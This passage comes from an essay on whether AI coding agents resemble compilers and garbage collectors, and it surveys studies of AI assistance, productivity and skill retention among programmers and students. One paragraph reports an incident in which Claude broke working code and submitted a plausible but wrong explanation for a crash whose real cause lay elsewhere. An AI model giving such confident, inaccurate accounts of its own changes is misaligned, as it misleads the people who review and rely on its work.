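A few figures give a rough idea of how rare these problems are. In Ray's data, Java projects had fewer memory errors than C and C++ projects but more than projects in other garbage-collected languages. About 29% of the memory errors in Java projects were leaks, like the history table that nobody consults. These numbers depend on the same error-prone labels as the rest of the study. On Android, about 4% of the Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, where programmers can do things the compiler can't check. The share is probably lower in ordinary business programs, because they don't have to deal directly with hardware as an operating system does.

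These shares are small, but they don't measure how much depends on that code. The rest of a program may rely on a single unsafe block, and a memory leak may crash a large online service on its busiest day.

### Can a few specialists serve everyone?

The garbage collector is itself the work of specialists. According to an estimate that Blackburn and colleagues cite, the main free version of Java contains 12 million lines of code and took 3,193 person-years to build. Divided among a million Java programmers (an invented round number), that is less than one working day each. Few occupations can share expertise with so little work per person. A plumber who understands a fault has to visit every house that has it, while a programmer can fix it once in the shared code.

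Specialists can even protect programmers who keep using an unsafe language. Chrome's engineers built MiraclePtr, which delays the reuse of freed memory while certain variables still point to it. Google (2024) reported that it neutralised 57% of the use-after-free vulnerabilities in Chrome's more privileged processes. The engineers who had written the faulty code didn't need to get better at managing memory. Specialists have also built their knowledge of garbage collectors into tools. Microsoft (2025) tested one that starts Java programs with memory settings suited to the machine. In its benchmark, a server handled 22% more work at its peak with 33% fewer collections.

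The specialists make mistakes too. In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab announced that its AI scanner had found several memory-safety bugs in Rust's standard library, the code that comes with the language. Bae (2026) explains in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* that much of this library uses unsafe code behind a safe interface, so some of the bugs could affect programmers who had written no unsafe code. Teaching every Rust user about memory would have been a poor remedy, because those programmers could hardly have prevented the bugs, while a correction to the library protects everyone who updates it.

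Discord's problem was different because the collector worked as designed. The trouble came from using it in a service that kept millions of records alive. An outside specialist could not have diagnosed that without learning how the service worked. A company with many programmers probably needs only one or two people who can do this kind of work, but a small firm may have nobody.

The specialists also need training, because Java programmers get much less practice managing memory in their ordinary work than C programmers did. Google is preparing a course module on unsafe Rust to teach its developers how to reason about code that the compiler can't check. Android still contains a lot of old C and C++, and its maintainers need to know how to manage memory by hand for as long as that code stays in use.

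## Is AI code generation the same kind of change as a compiler?

A few specialists can maintain a garbage collector for millions of programmers because the collector has one well-defined job. Many people argue from history that AI coding agents will work out the same way, with a few experts who understand the code while everyone else describes what they want.

1. Compilers, garbage collectors and other earlier layers took lower-level work away from programmers.
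2. Programmers as a group did not suffer.
3. AI coding agents are another such layer.
4. Therefore programmers as a group will not suffer from AI coding agents.

Haldar tells the history in its most favourable form. Fortran let scientists and engineers write their own programs, COBOL let companies train ordinary people within a few months, and the number of programmers grew dramatically. He adds that programming came to look more like clerical work, which Braverman would have called deskilling. There is good evidence that these languages let more people program, but growth in the number of programmers doesn't by itself show what happened to their jobs and pay.

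The third premise is easy to accept because almost any tool resembles a compiler in some way, but the conclusion follows only if agents resemble compilers in whatever protected programmers. Programmers were probably protected mainly because they could ignore the machine's instructions and still had plenty of other work to do. Five tests compare the tools on these points.

| Test | Compiler | Garbage collector | AI coding agent |
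|---|---|---|---|
| Does the input have a fixed meaning? | Yes, except where the language leaves a case undefined | Yes, the input is the set of links between objects in memory | No, if the input is ordinary language |
| Does the same input give equivalent behaviour? | Yes, in every defined case | Yes, apart from timing | Not reliably |
| Can people tell the tool's fault from the user's? | Yes, by the rules of the language | Yes, it must never free an object the program can reach | Only if the request was precise |
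| Can the user stop reading the output? | Almost always | Almost always | When mistakes are cheap or easy to see |
| Is the tool's share of the work fixed or growing? | Nearly fixed | Fixed | Growing |

If people must read an agent's code, they need to know how to program as well as how to direct the agent. If the agent's share of the work keeps growing, they may have no other work left to do.

### The best case for likeness

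In *LLMs are compilers*, published early in 2023, Haldar wrote that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system inside coding agents, turns English into C++ or Java as a compiler turns C++ or Java into assembly language. On this view, the prompt is the new source code, and what used to be source code is the output. He cited a study in which Copilot, a coding assistant, solved half of a set of beginners' problems at the first attempt and 60% of the rest after people reworded the problem, or about 80% altogether. Haldar also reported that when the output was bad, developers tended to change the prompt and try again, much as a programmer corrects the source and recompiles, or to write the code themselves, rather than debug the output.

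He expected LLMs to eventually become as reliable as compilers. Compilers needed time too. Programmers resisted Fortran at first, and Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, recalls that early compilers had bugs, especially when they optimised code. Assembly language remained the "court of last resort" for working out why a program failed. Much later, a developer of language tools still occasionally doubted a Microsoft C++ compiler, which mishandled variables declared in loops. He writes in *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* that LLMs give him the same feeling today.

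Critics objected to Haldar that compilers are deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and LLMs are not. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!* he replied that engineers have always built dependable systems from undependable parts. For example, a garbage collector runs at unpredictable moments, and programs that do several things at once do them in an unpredictable order. Programmers can manage LLMs in the same way, with clear specifications, tests and human checks.

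Haldar is right that a dependable tool can have unpredictable parts, but the unpredictability in his examples is less troublesome. When a garbage collector runs at an unexpected time, the program still finds the same hottest reading, perhaps a few milliseconds later. An agent that receives the same request twice may write one program that counts a faulty sensor's reading and another that leaves it out. Tests catch the difference only if somebody has thought about faulty sensors. A computer network can make a reliable connection out of an unreliable one because each message carries a check number that reveals damage, but a request in English has no such check.

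### Repeating an answer and getting it right

Martin Fowler, chief scientist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, agrees with Haldar about the size of the change. In *LLMs bring new nature of abstraction* (2025), he compares it to the move from assembly language to the first high-level languages. But he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get the same bugs, whereas a stored prompt may produce different behaviour each time. *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, a duncan.dev post about Fowler's article, points out that this variation ends once a programmer saves the generated code. A saved Java program does the same thing every day, whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

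The variation returns when someone changes the prompt to change the program. Many LLMs have a temperature setting, and turning it down to zero removes most of the randomness. Loukides explains that this doesn't help much, because programmers change prompts all the time and companies replace models without asking them, and either change can alter the output.

Fowler suggests accepting the variation. In an interview for The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AI will change software engineering*, he compares programmers to structural engineers, who allow a margin for the worst case, and predicts that people who leave too little margin will cause some noticeable failures. The comparison is limited, because structural engineers know fairly well how much wood and steel vary, and they can make a beam thicker than the calculation requires. A programmer can add tests but can't make a payroll program more correct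 than it needs to be.

Repeatability also seems less important than critics claim. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) makes a better objection, that a compiler preserves the meaning of a program and nothing guarantees that an LLM will. The security company's example is a C function that adds 1 to a whole number. Three leading models all translated it into the same Python code. In C, such a number usually can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and the language doesn't define what happens when a program adds 1 to that. Python gives 2,147,483,648.

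The models agreed perfectly but may all have been wrong, so a tool can produce repeatable results without being faithful. However, the example is weaker evidence against the models than Trail of Bits suggests. Their Python gives the right answer wherever the C function has defined behavior. It would fail only if the original programmer had relied on how one compiler handled the undefined case, and a human translator would have to ask about that too.

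### Whose mistake was it?

Suppose two weather stations tie for hottest and a program reports only one, but its user wanted both. If a programmer wrote the program in Java, the mistake is the programmer's, because under Java's rules the code specifies one station. But if an agent wrote it from the request "find the hottest station", no rule determines whether the agent misread the request or the user left something out. Trail of Bits treats an LLM's bug and its misreading of a prompt as "really the same thing".

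This affects whether the tool can improve the way compilers did. The blogger Aaron Eline writes that people can find a compiler's fault in its source code, repair it, and add a test so that it doesn't come back. Nobody can do that with the billions of numbers that make up an LLM. Mathematical proof can make compilers even more reliable. A testing program called Csmith found many bugs in the optimising parts of C compilers but none in the part of the CompCert compiler that its developers had proved correct. Companies can train better LLMs, but a new model may fail at something the old one did well.

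A 2025 incident at Trail of Bits shows how much knowledge it can take to find the cause of a failure. The company's plagiarism detector crashed when a developer ran it, and Claude attributed the crash to a function that called itself. It rewrote the function and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The tool's author found the explanation plausible, and the crash was gone, but the detector now produced no results. After some minutes of debugging, he found that the crash came from two of the developer's files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the computer could not tell apart. Claude had broken working code to fix a fault that lay elsewhere. The author noticed because he knew the function and had tests for it. Newer models would probably make this mistake less often.

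### What teams keep and read

When a team compiles a program, it keeps the source code and can discard the machine code. Most teams using AI agents do the reverse, keeping the generated code and discarding the conversation that produced it. *LLM-as-Compiler Is a Metaphor Your Codebase Can't Survive* (2026) compares prompts to chat messages and calls the generated code the real asset. In *Why the LLM-Programming Language Analogy Falls Short* (December 2025), David Kopec made the related point that earlier languages changed the source code, the intermediate product that people have to keep robust and maintainable. By contrast, a team that asks an agent for Java still has to maintain Java.

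How carefully someone has to read AI-generated code depends on the job. *I still care about the code* (2025), a Thoughtworks article, considers how bad a mistake would be, how likely it is, and how likely someone is to notice it. A person can check a simple marketing website by opening it and clicking around. *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* describes a contrasting case, in which a twenty-line request returns five thousand lines of code. The agent wrote them in a few minutes, but a person may need days to understand them. At a retreat that Fowler described in *Fragments* (July 2026), the main conclusion was that verifying code had replaced writing it as the bottleneck.

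Verification is much easier when an exact description of the right behaviour already exists. Fowler also reported that one group used LLMs to reimplement GNU Cobol, a free COBOL compiler, in 70,000 lines of Rust in three days. The group could give both compilers the same COBOL programs and look for differences, which is probably why Fowler stresses the value of good tests in such work. New software has no original to compare it with, but an old program is a precise specification, even if nobody ever wrote one down. Agents are therefore closest to compilers when they convert existing software.

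### Dijkstra against English

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra opposed programming in ordinary language. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he argued that people should regard formal symbols as a privilege rather than a burden, because a few simple rules exclude most kinds of nonsense that would easily go unnoticed in English. With algebra, schoolchildren can do what once took a genius. Dijkstra also warned that a new way of communicating with a machine can add work on both sides, because each side has to check its interpretation of the other's messages.

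If Dijkstra was right, using English can raise the minimum skill needed for exact work, even though anyone can type a request. A compiler rejects a program with an undefined variable, but someone writing in English has to notice missing details on their own. Dijkstra went too far when he guessed that machines that took instructions in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. Companies have built them, and they are easy to use for small programs.

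Haldar answers in *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* that Dijkstra had algorithms and operating systems in mind, where people can define correctness exactly. ("Vibe-coding" means accepting an AI's code without reading it.) Nobody can define correctness exactly for a social media app or most business software. Managers write what they want in ordinary English, programmers turn it into code, and both find out what they really wanted by trying the result. A tool that quickly produces a first version helps them do that.

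This is a good defence of coding agents, but it weakens Haldar's comparison with compilers. In the process he describes, the programmer works out what a vague request means and makes it exact, which no compiler ever did. Even with COBOL's English words, a person had to decide whether HOURS included overtime before the compiler could translate anything. If an agent now makes such decisions, it is taking over work that compilers left to programmers.

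### How Djinnlang turns an LLM into a compiler

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, set out to remove that freedom. In their language the programmer writes only a specification, and an LLM writes the program. For a list of temperature readings, it might look like this (adapted from their example):

```
func hottest(temps: seq<int>) -> r: int
requires |temps| >= 1:
    r in temps
    for t in temps:
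        t <= r
```

The second line requires at least one reading. The others require the answer, *r*, to be one of the temperatures, with no temperature higher than it. None of the lines gives a method for finding *r*. An ordinary translator turns the conditions into statements for Dafny, an existing system that checks proofs about programs, and the LLM has to supply the following.

1. A proof that at most one answer meets the conditions. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ both do, then *r*₁ ≤ *r*₂ and *r*₂ ≤ *r*₁, so they are equal.
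2. A proof that an answer exists for every permitted input.
3. Code that computes an answer and always finishes.
4. A proof that the code's answer meets the conditions.

The first proof is what makes the difference. Let *pre*(*x*) mean that the language permits the input *x*, and let *q*(*x*, *o*) mean that the output *o* meets the conditions for *x*. Then for every input and every pair of outputs, the LLM must prove that

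*pre*(*x*) and *q*(*x*, *o*₁) and *q*(*x*, *o*₂) together imply *o*₁ = *o*₂.

Suppose the programmer forgets `r in temps`. For readings of 19, 21 and 25, the answer could then be 25, 26 or 1,000, so the proof is impossible and the program doesn't compile. It also doesn't compile if the programmer asks for the hottest station and two stations might tie. The programmer has to decide how to break the tie, perhaps by choosing the lower station number, whereas an ordinary agent might decide without telling anyone.

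Dafny checks the code and proofs, and the LLM tries again until they pass. The translator also checks that the LLM hasn't altered the statements or skipped a proof. Since the specification allows only one output for each input, nobody needs to read the code, and the programmer can delete it and regenerate it. If the output is still wrong, the specification or the checking tools must be at fault. But when the LLM finds no proof, the programmer can't tell whether the specification contradicts itself, the proof is hard or the model is too weak. This problem didn't occur with any of the researchers' four programs.

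They had two systems compile three of those programs, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra. Both completed every proof.

| Program | Specification | Code by Claude | Code by GPT | Claude's time and cost | GPT's time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 lines | 303 lines | 76 lines | 1.8 hours, $51 | 13 minutes, $4.31 |
| File compressor | 81 lines | 448 lines | 72 lines | 6.3 hours, $236 | 23 minutes, $8.87 |
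| Interpreter for a small language | 166 lines | 257 lines | 187 lines | 1.3 hours, $73 | 13 minutes, $3.02 |

The line counts exclude the proofs, and the figures leave out a later round of optimisation. Henniger and colleagues call the cost absurd by the standards of ordinary compilers but small compared with that of writing proofs by hand.

Djinnlang is also a leaky abstraction, because the specification determines a program's output but not its speed or memory use. After optimisation, Claude's solver finished the hardest Sudoku test in 0.13 seconds, while GPT's took 47.8 seconds. GPT's first file compressor crashed on all three timed files because it ran out of one kind of memory, although Dafny had accepted every proof about it.

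It's also doubtful that Djinnlang lowers the skill floor. GPT's code for the compressor was shorter than the specification. The specification looks like a familiar kind of program, but all its lines hold at once, in any order, and an `if` without an `else` leaves the result unspecified instead of doing nothing. The researchers admit that this can seem alien at first. They made an LLM behave like a compiler by giving up ordinary language, which is what lets people without training use LLMs. *I still care about the code* had warned that whatever makes LLMs predictable may remove what makes them valuable.

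Other researchers want people to keep reading the code. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (Burke, 2026) describes a system that keeps explanations, code and tests together in one file for both people and agents. Burke starts from the computer scientist Peter Naur's view that the understanding of a program is mainly in its programmers' heads. An LLM doesn't learn from working on a program, so the programmers have to keep that understanding themselves. Burke has not yet tested whether the system helps them do this.

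### A share that keeps growing

Compilers have improved enormously since 1957 and garbage collectors have become faster, but compilers still only translate what a programmer has written, and garbage collectors still only reclaim memory. People still had to decide what a program should do, design it and find most of its faults.

Fred Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, used this division to argue in *No Silver Bullet* that no single tool would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. *Let's talk about LLMs*, a blog post of April 2026, applies his argument to AI. Some difficulties are accidental, such as releasing memory by hand, which many languages make unnecessary. Others are essential, such as working out exactly what the software should do. If a tool reduces a share *s* of the work to nothing and the rest takes as long as before, output per hour rises by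 a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*).

Brooks's rule of thumb was that coding takes one-sixth of the time on a project, so a tool that only writes code can raise output by at most 20%. A tenfold rise would require eliminating nine-tenths of all the work. The post concludes that LLMs can't come close to that, and cites a report by CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests, in which only 70.8% of attempts to merge changes into the main version of a program succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years. That fits the idea that faster coding moves the delay to checking, but the figure doesn't compare teams that use AI with teams that don't.

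The arithmetic is sound, but the limit applies only while the tool just writes code. The post concedes that a real breakthrough would have to reduce the essential difficulty, and that much of today's skill in directing LLMs would then become obsolete. Agents have started on that work by attempting design, which no compiler did, although the agents may do it badly. When asked to change how a program stores its data, an agent now reads the existing files, proposes a plan, writes code and tests, runs them and fixes any failures.

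The evidence that supporters of the compiler analogy rely on has changed just as much. In 2023 Haldar pointed to beginners' exercises. In 2026 Henniger and colleagues gave GPT 6 Astra the 4,088-line specification of Djinnlang's translator. Over several days, at an estimated cost of $1,950, it produced 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof. Attempts to compile earlier drafts of the specification had exposed four mistakes in it. For the three test programs, the LLMs also chose the algorithms. An LLM had written the specifications, the one part that Djinnlang is supposed to leave to people, and the researchers checked them.

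Compilers and garbage collectors each automated a limited set of tasks, which left programmers free to move on to harder ones. Agents are still taking on more tasks, and Autor and Thompson's model predicts a sudden drop in pay if they automate the last expert task. The third premise is therefore weakest for agents, the case the conclusion is about. Programmers may still do well if demand for software grows fast enough or if agents never master the hardest design work. But people who expect that need evidence about agents and the demand for software, because the history of compilers doesn't test it.

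## Experiments on AI assistance, learning and retained skill

The Bronze trial tested whether a garbage collector let more students finish a hard task, and whether those students learned less. Researchers have since studied the same two questions for AI assistants, with many more people and with professionals as well as students. They measure what people can do with the assistant to find out whether AI lowers the skill floor. They have to test people again without it to find out what they have learned or kept, because someone can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

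### Who gained from the early assistants

Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer each gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Results differed across the three experiments, and the combined estimate is imprecise enough that the true gain could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to use Copilot and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan. The companies designed and ran the trials, and two of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

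Copilot was a weak tool by later standards. It launched on an OpenAI model called Codex, whose first version solved 29% of a set of short Python exercises at the first attempt, as Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) note in *Vibe Coding*. (OpenAI later reused the name for a coding agent.)

Novices also gained the most from AI assistance in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied support agents who used an assistant built on an early GPT model. Productivity rose by 14% to 15% on average but by 34% for novices, according to a summary in Quispe and Xu's *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

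One exception to this pattern is a trial that gave small business owners in Kenya access to GPT-4. Its advice helped those who were already doing well and made the others' results worse, as Shen and Tamkin (2026) note in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. One explanation is that it is harder for a shopkeeper to know which of ten plausible ideas to ignore than for a support agent to tell whether a suggested reply answers the customer.

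Everyone in the software and customer support trials already had the job, so larger gains for novices show that the gap between colleagues narrowed. They don't show that people the company would have turned away could now do the work. Completion rates are better evidence about the skill floor, as they were in the Bronze trial. In a pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 20 programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library. Nine of the ten with an AI assistant finished, compared with six of the ten without one. That is a difference of only three people, but the screen recordings suggest a cause. Several people without AI got stuck on Python's own syntax, as Stefik and Siebert's beginners had. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints for their main study, where all 26 people with AI finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without it.

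The skill needed for a task may also rise again as soon as the AI tool is gone. In one experiment, non-technical consultants could do data science with AI but lost the extra ability when they lost access. The researchers compared AI to an "exoskeleton".

### METR's slowdown and its sequel

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied experienced developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 participants had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

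The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. People's estimates of how AI affects their work therefore seem unreliable, even when they are experts who have just finished the tasks.

The trial included no novices, so it can't show that experts gain less than beginners on the same tasks, but its results fit the idea that an assistant adds little to what someone already knows well. Michels and colleagues suggest instead that results conflict because AI speeds up work on new code, while the gains shrink or reverse on mature code. They add that no study they reviewed was designed to test this.

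METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

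METR considers even these figures unreliable, because developers now dislike working without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for only three of them. AI then saves 3 hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer submits only the other seven tasks, the trial will show no saving.

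METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the data, found speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with 6% for the whole sample. METR (2026) also tried a method that needs no volunteers, in which an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff members' work with Claude Code and estimated how long each task would have taken by hand. The staff appeared to work 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code, but the researcher who did the analysis calls this a soft upper bound and believes the true gain is substantially lower.

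### Agents at Microsoft

In early 2026 Microsoft gave its engineers access to two command-line AI coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, counted merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have passed review and become part of the main code. They used engineers who never tried the agents as a comparison group, and estimated that early users merged 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents. The gain lasted for the four months of the study.

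Engineers chose whether to use the agents, so this wasn't an experiment. They may have used them in weeks when their work was easier. An engineer can also merge more pull requests by splitting one change into three. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools. Still, they ran the same calculation for a date three months before the rollout and found no effect, which suggests that the early users' output wasn't already growing faster than other engineers'.

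Novices were no longer the only group that clearly benefited, as engineers with the shortest and the longest service gained more than those in the middle. The measured gain was especially large for people in their first year, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that new staff speed up anyway as they settle in. Junior engineers were also less likely to try Copilot CLI. One developer in the researchers' survey thought it suited experienced people, who could break the work into small pieces and check the results. The developer doubted that juniors who "don't know what they don't know" could use it as effectively.

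Quispe and Xu cite an economic model by Ide and Talamàs that had predicted part of this. In the model, AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable workers most, while AI that works by itself helps the most knowledgeable. The Copilot and customer support results fit the first prediction. The Microsoft study measured only agents, and its results fit the second only in part. Engineers with the longest service gained more than those in the middle, but so did the newest and the most junior.

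| Study | Tool or model | Result with AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Assistant built on an early GPT model | 14% to 15% higher productivity | Novices, 34% |
| Cui and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more time per task | Tested only experienced developers |
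| METR, second trial | Agents, models not named | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones | Too uncertain to tell |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Claude Code and Copilot CLI | 24% more merged pull requests | Shortest and longest service |

These studies differ in tools, participants and outcomes measured, so the table can't show how much of the change came from better models. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) left the model out of its comparisons, partly because several studies didn't report exactly which one they used.

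### Working in a language without learning it

Agents also let programmers work in languages they had never used. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on GitHub and identified the month each first used Claude Code. In that month, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 before, and about 1.2 of the languages did not appear in the data on their earlier work. Developers who had previously worked in few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who had worked in more.

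The agent may not have caused all of this, because a Python programmer who has already decided to write something in Rust might install Claude Code for that project. Quispe and Xu acknowledge this and describe their results as associations. They also distinguish what a programmer can produce with the agent from what a programmer can do unaided, and they don't claim that anyone learned Rust. In their model, the agent's work is worth nothing to a developer who can't specify and check it.

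If they are right, agents reduce the skill needed to write Rust, but mainly for people who can already program. A Python programmer understands loops, tests and faults, and the agent supplies the rest. Data on finished code can't show whether that programmer also learns some Rust along the way.

### Fifty-two programmers and a Python library

Shen and Tamkin, whose work Anthropic supported, ran the most direct test of what programmers learn while AI helps them. They used Trio, a Python library that lets a program keep several jobs going at once. A program that requests readings from five weather stations one after another spends most of its time waiting. With Trio, it can send all five requests and handle each reply as it arrives. Using Trio requires some new ideas, such as marking where one job may pause so another can run.

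The main study had 52 participants, all of whom used Python at least weekly and had never used Trio. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to work with a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search.

1. Everyone did a short warm-up exercise in ordinary Python, without AI.
2. They then had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. In the first they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. In the second they wrote a function to retrieve records and cope with missing ones.
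3. They then took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on finding faults, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

People with AI took about 23 minutes and people without it about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 17%, but the difference it reports, 4.15 points out of 27, is about 15 percentage points. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the study is too small to measure the effect precisely. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points.

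The largest difference was in questions about finding faults, perhaps because people with AI ran into fewer errors. In the recordings, the typical person with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the typical person without it. Someone who forgets to tell a Trio program to wait for a function gets a puzzling warning and has to work out what it means, which is the skill the quiz tested. People who had let the assistant write the code had seen fewer of these warnings, and some said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention.

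This is missed learning rather than lost skill, because nobody in the study knew Trio beforehand, although Shen and Tamkin themselves write of an "erosion" of skills. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) goes further and cites the trial to support a claim that unpractised skills waste away, which the trial can't support. Missed learning isn't confined to beginners, since experienced programmers also have to learn each new library. The trial found lower scores with AI among people with seven or more years of coding experience, who made up more than half the participants.

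It is harder to say how much the missing knowledge matters. The quiz came within minutes of the tasks, the participants received a flat fee for working as fast as they could, and most of them would never need Trio again. If agents always wrote correct Trio code, programmers could forget Trio as they have forgotten index registers. The result on finding faults is more worrying, because programmers need to find faults when they check an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more than their chat assistant did, since an agent requires less from its user, but they didn't test one.

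Keeping participants from using AI was difficult. In an early pilot, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about 25% did so despite a warning. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings.

### Six ways to use an assistant

The averages don't show the large differences within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

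| What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
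| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. That average is not enough to show that AI does no harm as long as people ask for explanations, though many readers of the study have probably drawn that conclusion.

The groups are much too small to show that some ways of using AI help people learn more than others. The best score in the table is the average of two people. If one had scored 40% and the other 86%, the average would have been 63%, below every other group that asked for explanations. People also chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or already better programmers, and might have learned just as much without AI. Comparing them with everyone who worked by hand is unfair, because the group without AI includes its least interested members,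 while the selected half of the AI group may not include theirs. The researchers say their analysis doesn't establish cause.

A better test would randomly assign some people to ask only about concepts and others to ask only for code. The recordings cast doubt on retyping the assistant's code as a simple remedy, since people who did so took longer but scored about the same as people who pasted it.

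### Students with and without the answers

In most other trials, AI improved students' work while they had it, but the results differ on what happened afterwards. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 55 programming students. Those who used ChatGPT scored 89% on the coding tasks, and the others scored 69%. On a quiz straight after the session, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. The ChatGPT users also did worse on a later quiz, by which time 41% of them couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. Recalling a line of code is a minor skill, but people who can't remember any of their code will probably find it hard to fix.

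A larger trial at the Technical University of Munich found no such harm. Bassner and colleagues randomly assigned 452 students in an introductory course to do a 90-minute Java exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor called Iris that gives advice but not solutions, or with neither. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that both kinds of AI raised scores on the exercise, but that students in all three groups learned about the same amount, as measured by a supervised test without AI. But the analysis covered only 275 of the 452 students. If weaker students were more likely to drop out of one group than another, the comparison would have the same problem as the Bronze trial's.

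The best-known harmful result comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse than the control group on a later exam without it, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). These are relative changes, so the 17% is not comparable with the gap in the Trio study. The exam is stronger evidence than a quiz on a library that participants don't need, because the students had a reason to learn the material. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students finished problems susceptible to its use faster and learned less from them.

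AI can also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence* reports that unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an exam taken without AI by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access had no clear effect. Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that workers in the customer support study handled chats faster during the assistant's outages than they had before they first got it. The results may differ partly because support agents see the suggested replies repeatedly and can learn them as phrases, whereas a student who copies a solution to one equation can't reuse it on the next.

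### Practice on Codeforces

Most of these trials lasted an hour or two, but programmers learn over years. Yao used records from Codeforces, a website where people solve programming puzzles and enter contests, to follow 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't supervise its users or enforce a ban on AI. Some of them also reached the finals of two international contests that do both, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics for school students.

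Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs it would probably leave. Someone who writes a solution by hand often submits it, fails a test, fixes a mistake and tries again within minutes, while someone who pastes an AI's solution is more likely to pass the first time. Yao combined three signs into a single measure of AI-style practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries.

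Among users who never appeared on the rosters of the supervised contests, those who shifted more towards AI-style practice improved more slowly after ChatGPT came out. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or roughly 6% of the group's average gain. The association was weaker and not statistically significant among users who did appear on the rosters. Among ICPC contestants who had started on Codeforces in the AI era, a larger shift was associated with higher team scores in the finals.

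Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice, while others use it to supplement their practice, for example by asking for a hint. Both groups use Codeforces, but the qualifying rounds for the contests prohibit AI, so most of those who qualify are from the second group.

The explanation is plausible, but Yao didn't observe either kind of use. Programmers who are just getting better also solve more problems at the first attempt, and better programmers would raise a team's score. Yao's comparison with contestants who started before the AI era partly addresses this, unless the two generations differ in other ways. The shift in practice also didn't coincide neatly with the release of either Copilot or ChatGPT. The contest result is only borderline, since chance alone would produce a link at least that strong 5.5% of the time.

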